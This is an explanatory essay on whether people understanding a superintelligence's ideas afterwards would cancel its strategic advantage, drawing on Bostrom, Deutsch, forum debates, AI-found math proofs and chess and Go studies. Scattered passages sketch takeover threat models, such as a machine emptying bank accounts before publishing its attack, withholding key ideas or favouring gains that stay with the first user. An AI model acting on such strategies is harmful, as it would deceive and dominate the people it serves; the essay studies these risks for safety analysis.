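# Whether understanding a superintelligence's ideas afterwards would cancel its strategic advantage

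## The argument that explanation would remove the advantage

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known treatment of the idea, and it compares people's position beside such a machine to that of gorillas beside people. The fate of gorillas now depends more on human decisions than on anything the gorillas do. Bostrom argued that if someone built a machine that outthought everyone by a wide enough margin, the human future would depend on the machine in the same way.

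The comparison with gorillas is weak in one respect, because a superintelligence could presumably explain its inventions and plans to people, whereas nobody can explain a mining permit to a gorilla. People could go through the steps and see why they work. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, and hardly any of them would have discovered it on their own. Some people therefore make the cancellation argument, which holds that better ideas alone could not give a superintelligence lasting power over humans, because an idea no longer favors the mind that had it first once everyone understands it. Whether this argument works depends partly on what kind of superiority the machine has and how big its lead is. Bostrom supplied the usual terms for both.

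### Forms of superintelligence and the size of the lead

A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's terms, does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence thinks qualitatively better than humans and can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have some cognitive capability and people who lack it. He also describes a collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together on jobs that can be divided into parts.

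According to *Superintelligence 5*, the installment of an online reading group that covers this chapter, Bostrom held that each of these forms suits different tasks but that any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a very fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. He also expected machines to have large physical advantages over brains, with components about ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster. These hardware speeds don't measure how fast a machine would think, because a single thought may take a great many operations.

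A real system may only partly fit the definition of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which criticizes the linear picture of AI progress, argues that AI will probably be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will sometimes combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. Such a system might fall short of superintelligence but still be far ahead of humans in an important field.

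A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might be far from sufficient today. Domination may require safety from every existing and future attack as well as the power to destroy, so a machine could do terrible harm without holding a decisive advantage. Even if explaining a superintelligence's ideas would cancel its advantage, that would rule out only lasting rule by better ideas, and a single catastrophe would still be possible.

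Readers discussed historical cases in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the same reading group's installment on this concept. Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities and then kept building more. A commenter called Lumifer doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route much harder. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if a project with a billion-dollar budget raised its productivity a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a decisive lead was plausible mainly if capabilities jumped fast and surprised most of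 the world.

The commenters disagreed about whether a country under attack could recover in time, not about whether the weaker side could understand the bomb. Soviet physicists understood it well and tested their own in 1949. The question of recovering in time also applies to the cancellation argument.

### The argument in five premises

People usually put the argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it needs five premises:

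1. For every idea the machine uses, there is an explanation that capable people can follow.
2. Whoever follows an idea can use it or counter it about as well as its author.
3. The explanation and the human response to it come before the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can undo or counter the effects of the machine's action.
4. The ideas that the machine explains include the ones that matter for power.
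5. People can follow the explanations as fast as they arrive.

If all five hold, people always understand the machine's important ideas while there is still time to act on them, so the ideas give it no lasting advantage. This conclusion covers only ideas. If a machine owned most of the world's factories, explanation would not remove the power that came from owning them.

In this report, following an explanation means understanding step by step why someone else's idea works. This is easier than discovering the idea, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that difference.

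An invented example makes the premises easier to tell apart. Suppose a machine finds a new way to break the encryption that protects bank transfers. A good cryptographer might learn the mathematics in a month, which satisfies premise 1. Premise 2 fails if the attack also takes computing power or practiced skill that the cryptographer lacks. Premise 3 fails if the machine empties the accounts before it publishes the proof. Premise 4 fails if the machine publishes a harmless theorem and withholds the attack, even if everything it publishes is true. Premise 5 fails if the machine finds a thousand such attacks a day, because even with full explanations of them all, the cryptographers will still be working through the first batch when the next thousand arrive.

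In each of those failures, the cryptographer was able to understand the attack. But most of the published argument about humans and superintelligence has concerned premise 1, so the case for that premise is worth assessing.

### Deutsch's case that people could understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, has given the best-known defense. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he rejects the fear that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, machines that can think about anything people can) might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think whatever an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity",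 and technology can equalize both. People have used aids to thinking since the invention of writing and tallying, and he expects whatever hardware speeds up machines to speed up human thought too.

Deutsch explained the reasoning in more detail in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that hardware puts some calculations out of human reach in practice. For example, nobody could solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. He counted these as limits of speed and memory, which people could extend as far as any other entity could.

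The structure of human brains may also make some concepts impossible for people to grasp. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond people just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered with a thought experiment in which some beings have a special organ for a concept that humans lack. The organ is hardware that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person with the device would have the concept too.

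This is a good answer to Rees, but it establishes something slightly different from premise 1. The person in Deutsch's example gains her understanding through a device attached to her brain. The cancellation argument works only if people can follow a written or spoken explanation with the brains they have, perhaps helped by notes and a computer.

Patel also asked whether some interesting problems might be insoluble in principle. Deutsch replied that anyone who claims a problem is insoluble must explain why, and that a general warning against hubris does not do this. He thought that even a proven limit might not prevent understanding. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists would lose some of their predictions, but they would write the function as f(x) and continue studying its properties.

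### What finite minds can follow

The step from emulating a computation to understanding it is where Deutsch's argument looks weakest. Take the Ackermann function, which three short rules define for whole numbers:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

A patient teenager can apply these rules. The values start small but grow very quickly, and A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. With unlimited paper and time, a person could in principle compute A(5, 5) line by line, but she would not understand the number she ended up with. She could not explain it, connect it with other things she knows, or notice if she had made a mistake a billion pages back. A mathematician who has never computed a large value can still understand quite well why the function grows so fast. Universality in the computer scientist's sense guarantees only that a person could carry out the steps,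 not that she would understand the result.

It doesn't really guarantee even that, because a universal computer has unlimited memory, so the notebook would have to be endless. No notebook that fits in the observable universe could hold the digits of A(5, 5). People also have small working memories and live for about a century at most. If an idea only makes sense to a mind that can keep ten thousand parts in view at once, then the limit on how much people can hold in mind also limits which ideas they can have.

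Since Deutsch counts all thinking as computation, he can answer that understanding is one more program, which a brain with enough added memory could run. He may be right, but the person who understood the idea would then be the augmented one. She might be no better able to explain it to her former self than a physicist is to explain the use of group theory in semiconductor physics to a five-year-old, who could learn to manipulate the symbols without having any idea why he was doing it.

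Patel objected that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level on a national literacy survey, which means they could not reliably find the expiry date on a driver's license or total a deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could learn it. Deutsch argued that a difference affecting a quarter of the population must be one of software, by which he meant knowledge, culture and motivation. He compared these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch thought that a factor the studies had not controlled for, such as how adults treat a child at a certain age, could produce the same correlation.

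The argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute about IQ. Deutsch himself accepts that someone from a culture without modern logic and mathematics would have to learn much more than a new language before quantum computing made sense. So on both his account and Patel's, many adults will not follow a hard idea in the time they have. This is why premise 1 is limited to capable people. It requires only that somebody can follow each explanation, which is much easier to defend.

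Another doubt comes from Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, which argues that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce and gave them no special ability to understand black holes or protein folding. It adds that physicists accepted quantum mechanics because its predictions are accurate, though most of them still cannot make sense of it. The evolutionary point is fair but vague, because it doesn't show where the limit lies, and people did invent quantum mechanics. The point about physicists is more useful. If it is right, engineers built lasers and semiconductors on a theory that hardly anyone understands. People can then gain power from an idea without understanding it, and presumably a machine could too.

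Premise 1 might still fail in particular fields. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim asks whether important domains have solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and humans could not. He notes that real salesmen find good enough routes even though the general routing problem is hard, and he worries more about social life, where a machine might manipulate people toward outcomes of its choosing. Nobody has shown that such solutions exist. Chess grandmasters have picked up ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, which is some evidence for premise 1. On balance, premise 1 looks plausible for a wide range of ideas but is unproven for all of them. A critic can accept it and still reject the cancellation argument.

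### Why the conclusion does not follow from comprehension

In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, DragonGod objected to the claim that humans would be to a superintelligence what ants are to humans. DragonGod suspected that the median human is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee. The argument was that somewhere between the bee and the human, minds became universal learners, able to grasp anything that any agent can grasp if they have enough time and the right aids. Beyond that point, minds can be faster and have larger memories, but there is no further step of the same kind. DragonGod anticipated the objection that an ant's brain may also be a universal computer, and replied that nobody can teach an ant to use it as one.

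Some replies challenged universality itself. One commenter asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, or one with an IQ of 80 or 90, and at exactly what score universality appears. If there is no such score, universality comes in degrees, and a machine might have more of it than any human.

Others who replied did not dispute the claim but denied that it was reassuring. The commenter tailcalled listed the sciences and trades he knew nothing about and noted that he could work on only one task at a time. A machine could be expert in all of those fields at once, find plans that combine them, and run millions of tasks in parallel. John Wentworth compared a medieval lord with a technologist who is making gunpowder. The technologist's lead is modest, but the lord has no idea what is going on. A medieval mind could understand gunpowder, and someone could have taught the lord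 the recipe in an afternoon, but learning it after his walls were down would not have helped him.

Another commenter gave the example of cutting one's error rate from 5 percent to 0.000001 percent, an improvement in degree that makes much longer plans workable. If each step of a plan can fail independently and any failure ruins the whole, a plan of a hundred steps succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time at the higher rate (0.95 to the hundredth power), while a plan of a million steps succeeds about 99 percent of the time at the lower rate. A human could read any single step of that longer plan and find nothing strange in it.

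One commenter thought DragonGod was asking the wrong question, writing that whether an AGI could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years is "not an important question for AGI risk". The same commenter admitted to having no idea of the answer. Another agreed with DragonGod that nothing is qualitatively higher than general intelligence, but still considered ants and humans a pretty good comparison for the difference in effective power. This second commenter more or less accepts premise 1 but rejects the conclusion.

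DragonGod had a reason to think that sheer quantity would matter less than the people replying assumed. Many useful kinds of thinking involve search, and the computation a search requires often grows exponentially with its depth. If each further step of lookahead doubles the work, a machine ten million times faster can search only about 23 steps further in the same time, since 2 to the power of 23 is roughly 8 million. This is a serious point against extravagant claims about speed, but it is less reassuring about the danger of a fast machine. An extra 23 steps could easily decide a contest, and the machine would also gain time on problems where it looks no further ahead than a person would.

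Understanding a superintelligence's idea cancels its advantage only if people understand it in time to respond. Let T be the time people need to follow the idea and respond to it, and let D be the time between receiving the explanation and the point of no return. Premise 1 establishes, at most, that T is finite. The cancellation argument needs T to be smaller than D, but D depends on what the machine does and when it chooses to explain, not on the universality of the human brain. If the explanation arrives after the point of no return, D is negative and even instant understanding comes too late.

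A speed superintelligence is the clearest example of a machine whose advantage wouldn't depend on ideas beyond human understanding. By definition it does only what a human mind can do, but faster, so arguments about alien concepts and missing brain hardware don't apply to it. It might still gain a decisive strategic advantage by doing a century of ordinary research while its rivals do a year's worth. Someone can fully accept what Deutsch writes about universality and still fear such a machine.

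Deutsch's remark that technology can equalize speed and memory has the same difficulty. It describes what people could eventually build or attach to themselves. That equipment would protect them only if they had it before the machine's lead became decisive, and until they have it, the machine has the faster hardware. Patel also doubted that people could expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily.

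Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, exactly as humans are, and he expects safety to come from giving them full rights and the same membership in an open society that people have. His optimism rests on a claim about what such minds would want, not on anyone's ability to follow their ideas. The argument that explanation would remove their advantage was supposed to work whatever they wanted.

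## What a person gains by following an explanation

Premise 2 of the cancellation argument holds that whoever follows an idea can use it or counter it about as well as its author. In a classroom this is often true. A student who understands the Pythagorean theorem can tell that it is correct, explain why, and work out how long a ladder must be to reach a window. With newer and harder ideas these abilities tend to come apart, and a person can gain one of them without the others. Five of them matter for premise 2:

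1. recognizing that an idea works
2. seeing why it works
3. using it for a purpose of one's own
4. anticipating it before anyone uses it
5. inventing the next idea

In a long contest with an idea's author, a person might need not only to use or counter that idea but also to anticipate the author's next one or invent one herself. A mathematical proof from May 2026 illustrates the differences between these abilities, because the mathematicians who studied it wrote about what they could do with it and what they had missed before they saw it.

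### One proof, five abilities

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n dots on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a dot far from the edge has four neighbors at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid until the old distance of 5 becomes 1 therefore gives about three times as many unit pairs. Larger, well-chosen distances do even better, though the number of neighbors per dot grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by much. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* (2026), nobody proved or disproved the conjecture for eighty years.

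An internal OpenAI model then disproved Erdős's conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments from each of its nine authors. The proof treats the dots of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. It then replaces this number system with larger ones, in which each number has a position in f different planes at once. Some of these numbers lie exactly one unit from zero in every plane. Adding one of them to any other number moves that number by exactly one unit, so a single plane contains many pairs of dots one unit apart. As f grows, the number of dots n is at most A^f and the number of unit pairs is at least about B^f, where A and B are constants and B is larger. There are then at least about n^(log B / log A) pairs.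 This exponent is fixed and greater than 1, which Erdős's conjecture ruled out.

A person can recognize that this proof works without seeing why. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. But he had seen the reactions of colleagues who understood it, and he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

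The gap was wider in September, when OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians broadly accepted the result because it came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a correct solution. A mathematician who worked through all 166 pages might therefore understand a different proof from the one the computer checked.

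People can sometimes close this gap afterwards. The first AI proof for Erdős problem 728, in January 2026, existed only as Lean code, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives a readable version that its author extracted with ChatGPT's help. In other cases experts cannot agree whether the idea works. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes an AI-generated counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, that was still in dispute four weeks after its release.

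The unit distance proof is fairly easy to follow by the standards of research mathematics. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the shortened version takes a few pages and requires a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Applying the proof to other problems is harder. Will Sawin, who understood it well enough to simplify it, considered using it on two neighboring problems and found serious obstacles in both. One problem is to find how few different distances n dots can have among them. Each helpful prime number p would improve that count only by a factor of about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to make up for the losses from using a larger number system.

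Mathematics teachers also test these abilities separately. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021) lists seven kinds of question from a framework by Mejia-Ramos and colleagues. Some ask what a term means or why a claim follows, and another asks the student to apply the method in a different context.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who cannot use an idea has understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that Catherine Elgin and others think understanding includes an ability to handle new cases, as a mechanic does when she makes sense of an engine she has never seen. Alison Hills concludes that telling people something rarely gives them understanding, because it rarely gives them skills. Stephen Grimm answers that if a friend explains her lateness with the word "traffic", a listener with the right background understands at once. Emily Sullivan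 and Kareem Khalifa deny that understanding requires any special ability that ordinary knowledge does not.

A defender of the cancellation argument must use the same meaning of "understanding" in both premises. If understanding includes skill, people who understand an idea can use it, but reading an explanation may not be enough to make them understand. If people can gain understanding just by being told something, as they can with traffic news, premise 1 is easier to satisfy, but premise 2 needs separate support. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that they often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't, so a reader could sincerely say she had followed an explanation and then fail the first time she tried to apply it.

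Sawin found one impressive use for the unit distance proof, which was to strengthen its result. The simplified version guarantees an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014 in the same month (*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, 2026). With the earlier exponent, the number of dots must grow by a factor of about 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10³⁷ to double the guaranteed number of unit pairs per dot. With Sawin's exponent, a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ is enough.

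Yet none of the nine had anticipated the idea. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Sawin explained that the route was easy to miss because, for any fixed f, the natural way to extend Erdős's grid gives only the bound that Erdős already had, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a larger f would help. Jacob Tsimerman came closest. He had looked for a counterexample among number systems with bounded f, and he thought of letting f grow, but he found the prospect "very scary" and made no progress.

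Tsimerman's attempt also shows that someone can partly anticipate an idea without being able to produce it. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. A rough forecast takes much less skill. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose victory over a human is easy to predict even though its moves are not. Rough forecasts can help with defense, since a bank that expects some attack on its encryption can keep offline records without knowing what the attack will be.

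### The air conditioner in the Middle Ages

Yudkowsky calls a more severe failure to anticipate strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that others lack and can use them to make plans that they would not recognize in advance as successful. His example is somebody in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but if a visitor from the present showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

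An air conditioner circulates a fluid that boils at a low temperature. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which makes it hot, and the hot vapor gives off heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a region of lower pressure, where it evaporates and gets cold enough to draw heat out of the house. The medieval observer doesn't know how pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity could drive the compressor, so even a perfect copy of the blueprint would look to him like an odd arrangement of pipes.

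The example depends on nobody running the machine or explaining it to the observer. Once someone runs it, he can tell that it works by standing in front of it. He already knows that wet skin cools as it dries, and a teacher could show him that air warms when she compresses it quickly in a closed tube. With perhaps a few weeks of lessons, he could see why the whole cycle works. So even in this example, people can learn the physics. The example shows that the observer would fail to anticipate the machine, but it gives no evidence that he couldn't follow an explanation, so it doesn't refute premise 1.

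The air conditioner example counts more strongly against premise 2. After his lessons, the observer still couldn't build an air conditioner, because he would have no electricity, sealed metal tubing or suitable fluid. He might foresee the refrigerator, which uses the same cycle, but the lessons would not help him foresee radio or vaccines. If the visitor from the present were an enemy, the observer could prepare only for the kinds of attack he had learned to imagine.

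How much this matters depends on the domain. Yudkowsky notes that a person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, because the game is small enough to master completely. He also observes that a machine could surprise people without being smarter than they are, by searching where they seldom look. The unit distance proof partly fits that description, since most specialists had assumed the conjecture was true.

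### The last idea and the next one

The visitor could keep teaching the observer one modern invention at a time, and after each lesson he would still know others that he had not explained. A person who follows an explanation gets one idea, while its author still has the ability that produced it and can go on to the next idea.

In a simple model, this lead can persist even if people come to understand every idea. Suppose a machine finds a useful idea every ten days, and people take thirty days to understand each one, with enough readers that no backlog builds up. Everyone eventually understands every idea, but at any moment there are about three that only the machine understands. If the machine produces v ideas a day and people take L days to learn each one, its lead is v × L ideas, however many people have already learned. The lead shrinks only if people learn faster, the machine slows down,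 or people start producing comparable ideas themselves.

Gowers and his research group informally think of a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. This measure helps explain why producing an idea is so much harder than learning it. A hint made up of k yes-or-no choices has 2^k possible versions, so an expert without the hint might have to try them all. The total difficulty is then roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to rebuild the proof from the right hint. If k is 20 and each trial takes a day, the hint can save its reader about a million days on that problem, but the next problem needs a different hint.

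In the unit distance case, Gowers thought the hints would be quite short. The first would be to look for a counterexample. That is a single yes-or-no choice, though an unusually valuable one because most of the experts believed no counterexample existed. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to let the number systems grow while keeping the relevant primes small. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. She added that without the model's claim, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble them.

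Wood's judgment is a reason not to exaggerate the model's ability. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* similarly quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". A superintelligence would presumably find ideas that need much longer hints. But even with short hints and familiar tools, the model found a proof that people could have found but had not.

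Readers can pick up some of a generator's ability from its explanations, in the form of habits. Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, read the model's record of its reasoning and noticed that most of its effort went into constructing a counterexample to a widely held belief. Mathematicians can learn from this to spend more time trying to disprove what they believe. Other parts of the ability are harder to share. Thomas Bloom credited the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, and Tsimerman thought such systems could work for longer on treacherous problems without getting overwhelmed. Reading a proof carefully doesn't give a person more time to work on such problems.

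OpenAI's results in 2026 fit the model fairly closely. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit distance announcement, dated May 20, and a further paper on ten advances in mathematics and computer science, dated August 1. The Navier–Stokes proof came on September 8. Mathematicians were still trying to understand it on October 26, when OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems, as the Hindustan Times reported.

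### The best case for premise 2

The strongest point for premise 2 is that people can share ideas without using them up. If a machine explains a better battery to a thousand engineers, each of them has the whole idea. An explanation may also supply a method, which readers can apply to problems its author never considered. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that much of the value of explaining past events is that the effort to understand them helps people predict and intervene later. By Gowers's measure, a good method shortens the hints a person will need for related problems.

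Sawin's exponent is one example, and a later one involves the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says roughly that any network with enough connections must contain every branching pattern of a certain size. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026) was in its final proofreading when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture. The paper gained a new section in which its human authors adapt the proof to a more general conjecture of their own, which they say they did without any further use of AI.

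Students often surpass their teachers. Michael Faraday started as an assistant to the chemist Humphry Davy and went on to discover electromagnetic induction. If humans learned general methods from a superintelligence, they might likewise take some of those methods further than the machine had.

This defense works best for general methods in fields that change slowly. A chemist who learns a new way to make a catalyst can use it for decades, and it hardly matters to her that the inventor understood it a year earlier. The defense works less well when a student has to catch up with a teacher who keeps learning. Faraday made his great discovery after his teacher, Davy, had died, but a superintelligence would not have to stop working, and it could read its students' papers as soon as they appeared. It also benefits from people's ability to share ideas without losing them. Wang thought the reasoning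 behind the unit distance proof had probably drawn on earlier work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, so the machine may have learned a method from people before it taught them one.

Understanding a superintelligence's ideas afterwards would not cancel its advantage in contests that depend on the next move. A chess player who loses to a brilliant combination can study it afterwards, see why every move was strong, and perhaps use the same pattern against a weaker opponent later. But she has still lost the game, and the winner can play something else in a rematch. The same holds for an attack on a computer network if the attacker has another one ready by the time the defenders understand the first.

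### What happens to an idea once people know it

Premise 2 also treats all ideas alike, although disclosure affects them in different ways. Some lose their force when the other side learns about them. An ambush works only on people who don't expect it, and an attacker can exploit a software flaw only until someone fixes it. Premise 2 is plausible for ideas like these, because defenders don't need to be as clever as whoever found the flaw. They only need to understand it well enough to fix it, but they also need time to install the fix. If the explanation arrives before then, everyone who reads it can carry out the attack.

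Other ideas still work after everyone understands them. A cheaper way to make fertilizer works equally well for the company that invented it and for a competitor that reads the recipe, provided the competitor has a suitable factory. The inventor no longer has the process to itself but can keep using it. Most of mathematics is like this, and so is the physics behind the air conditioner. Some weapons are too, which is why the words "use it or counter it" in premise 2 matter. A country that learns how to make a new explosive can make its own, but knowing the recipe will not protect its cities from another country's explosives.

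With some other ideas, whoever uses them first keeps the gains. Suppose a trader works out from public maps that a cheap piece of land must contain copper, and buys it. If she explains her reasoning to the whole town the next day, she will still own the land. The race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem was partly like this. NPR reported that OpenAI heard rumors on September 1 of a breakthrough on two famous problems and then set some 10,000 AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been closing in on a solution themselves, and Buckmaster said the announcement forced him to publish preliminary results in a hurry. Other mathematicians may come to understand OpenAI's proof better than anyone at the company does, but they can no longer be the first to publish one.

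One idea can have all of these effects. In the earlier example of a machine that breaks bank encryption and empties the accounts, the attack stops working once the banks change their encryption. The mathematics behind the attack remains useful to every cryptographer, and the machine keeps the money unless somebody can recover it. A machine seeking lasting power would therefore have good reason to look for ideas whose gains stay with the first user, and it could explain many of them afterwards without losing those gains.

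## What human players gained from superhuman Go and chess programs

Premise 2, the claim that following an idea is enough to use or counter it, is hard to test in most fields. If a company studies a rival's invention and still loses to it, it may have lacked money, equipment, or some detail the rival kept secret. Chess and Go avoid these complications. Both players know all the rules and have the same kinds of pieces, and anyone can download a program that plays far better than the world champion and see the move it would play in any position.

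Computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s. In Go this happened in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Professionals in both games now routinely train with such programs. If premise 2 held for games, this training should have brought the best players close to the programs' level. The players' moves are on record, so researchers can check how close they came.

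### Teaching chess ideas to world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A preprint appeared in 2023.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and evaluating the resulting positions with a neural network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from the same search. They looked for a direction v in the space of these numbers such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the list for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ is the list for its counterpart in a worse line. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero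 selected moves to increase. The researchers favored directions that used few of the numbers, so that each would stand for a single idea.

They then discarded all but about 17 in every thousand candidates, in two stages. First, they tested whether each idea was teachable by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checking whether that version improved on new examples. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Next, they dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because positions from human games accounted for those ideas about as well as positions from AlphaZero's games did. The grandmasters therefore studied only ideas that the weaker version had learned quickly, so their results provide little evidence about the rest of what AlphaZero learned.

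The teaching had three phases. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four of the ideas, without knowing what the ideas were. He then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, he solved new puzzles on the same ideas. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and final tests, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
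|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, bringing White's bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, lets Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for less valuable pieces and still stand better. If the pawn were still on its starting square, the same trade would leave White losing. A club player can follow this in a few minutes, but the grandmaster, one of the strongest players in the world, didn't find it. He solved none of four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and two of four after it.

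The evidence is thin, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The study had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time on puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange-looking move, a possibility the researchers raise. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, and the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each idea counts as one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not precisely measured.

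Taken at face value, the experiment supports premise 1 better than premise 2. The grandmasters understood and admired the solutions, and one called an idea very nice but hard to spot. Yet together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 just after it, so they still missed more than half of the puzzles on ideas they had just been taught. They found it much easier to recognize that a move worked than to anticipate the next move of the same kind. Perhaps they would have done better with more time, or with a teacher who explained the ideas in words, since AlphaZero's continuations show what to play without giving a reason.

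### Seventy years of Go moves

The Go studies cover many more people and test what players can do in real games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory, and a player removes a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They graded the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after her own move and after KataGo's preferred move. If her move left her with a 49 percent chance and KataGo's would have left her with 52 percent, her move scored 97 out of 100.

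The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not previously played in the records. These new moves improved by about 1.1 percentage points of winning chance, and all other moves by about 0.6. Before the programs arrived, a new move was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage of a game, but afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

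Players could have produced some of this improvement by memorizing the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games have reached a position with no precedent. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would not have helped. So professionals had learned something they could use for their own purposes, which premise 2 requires and which the chess experiment could only suggest.

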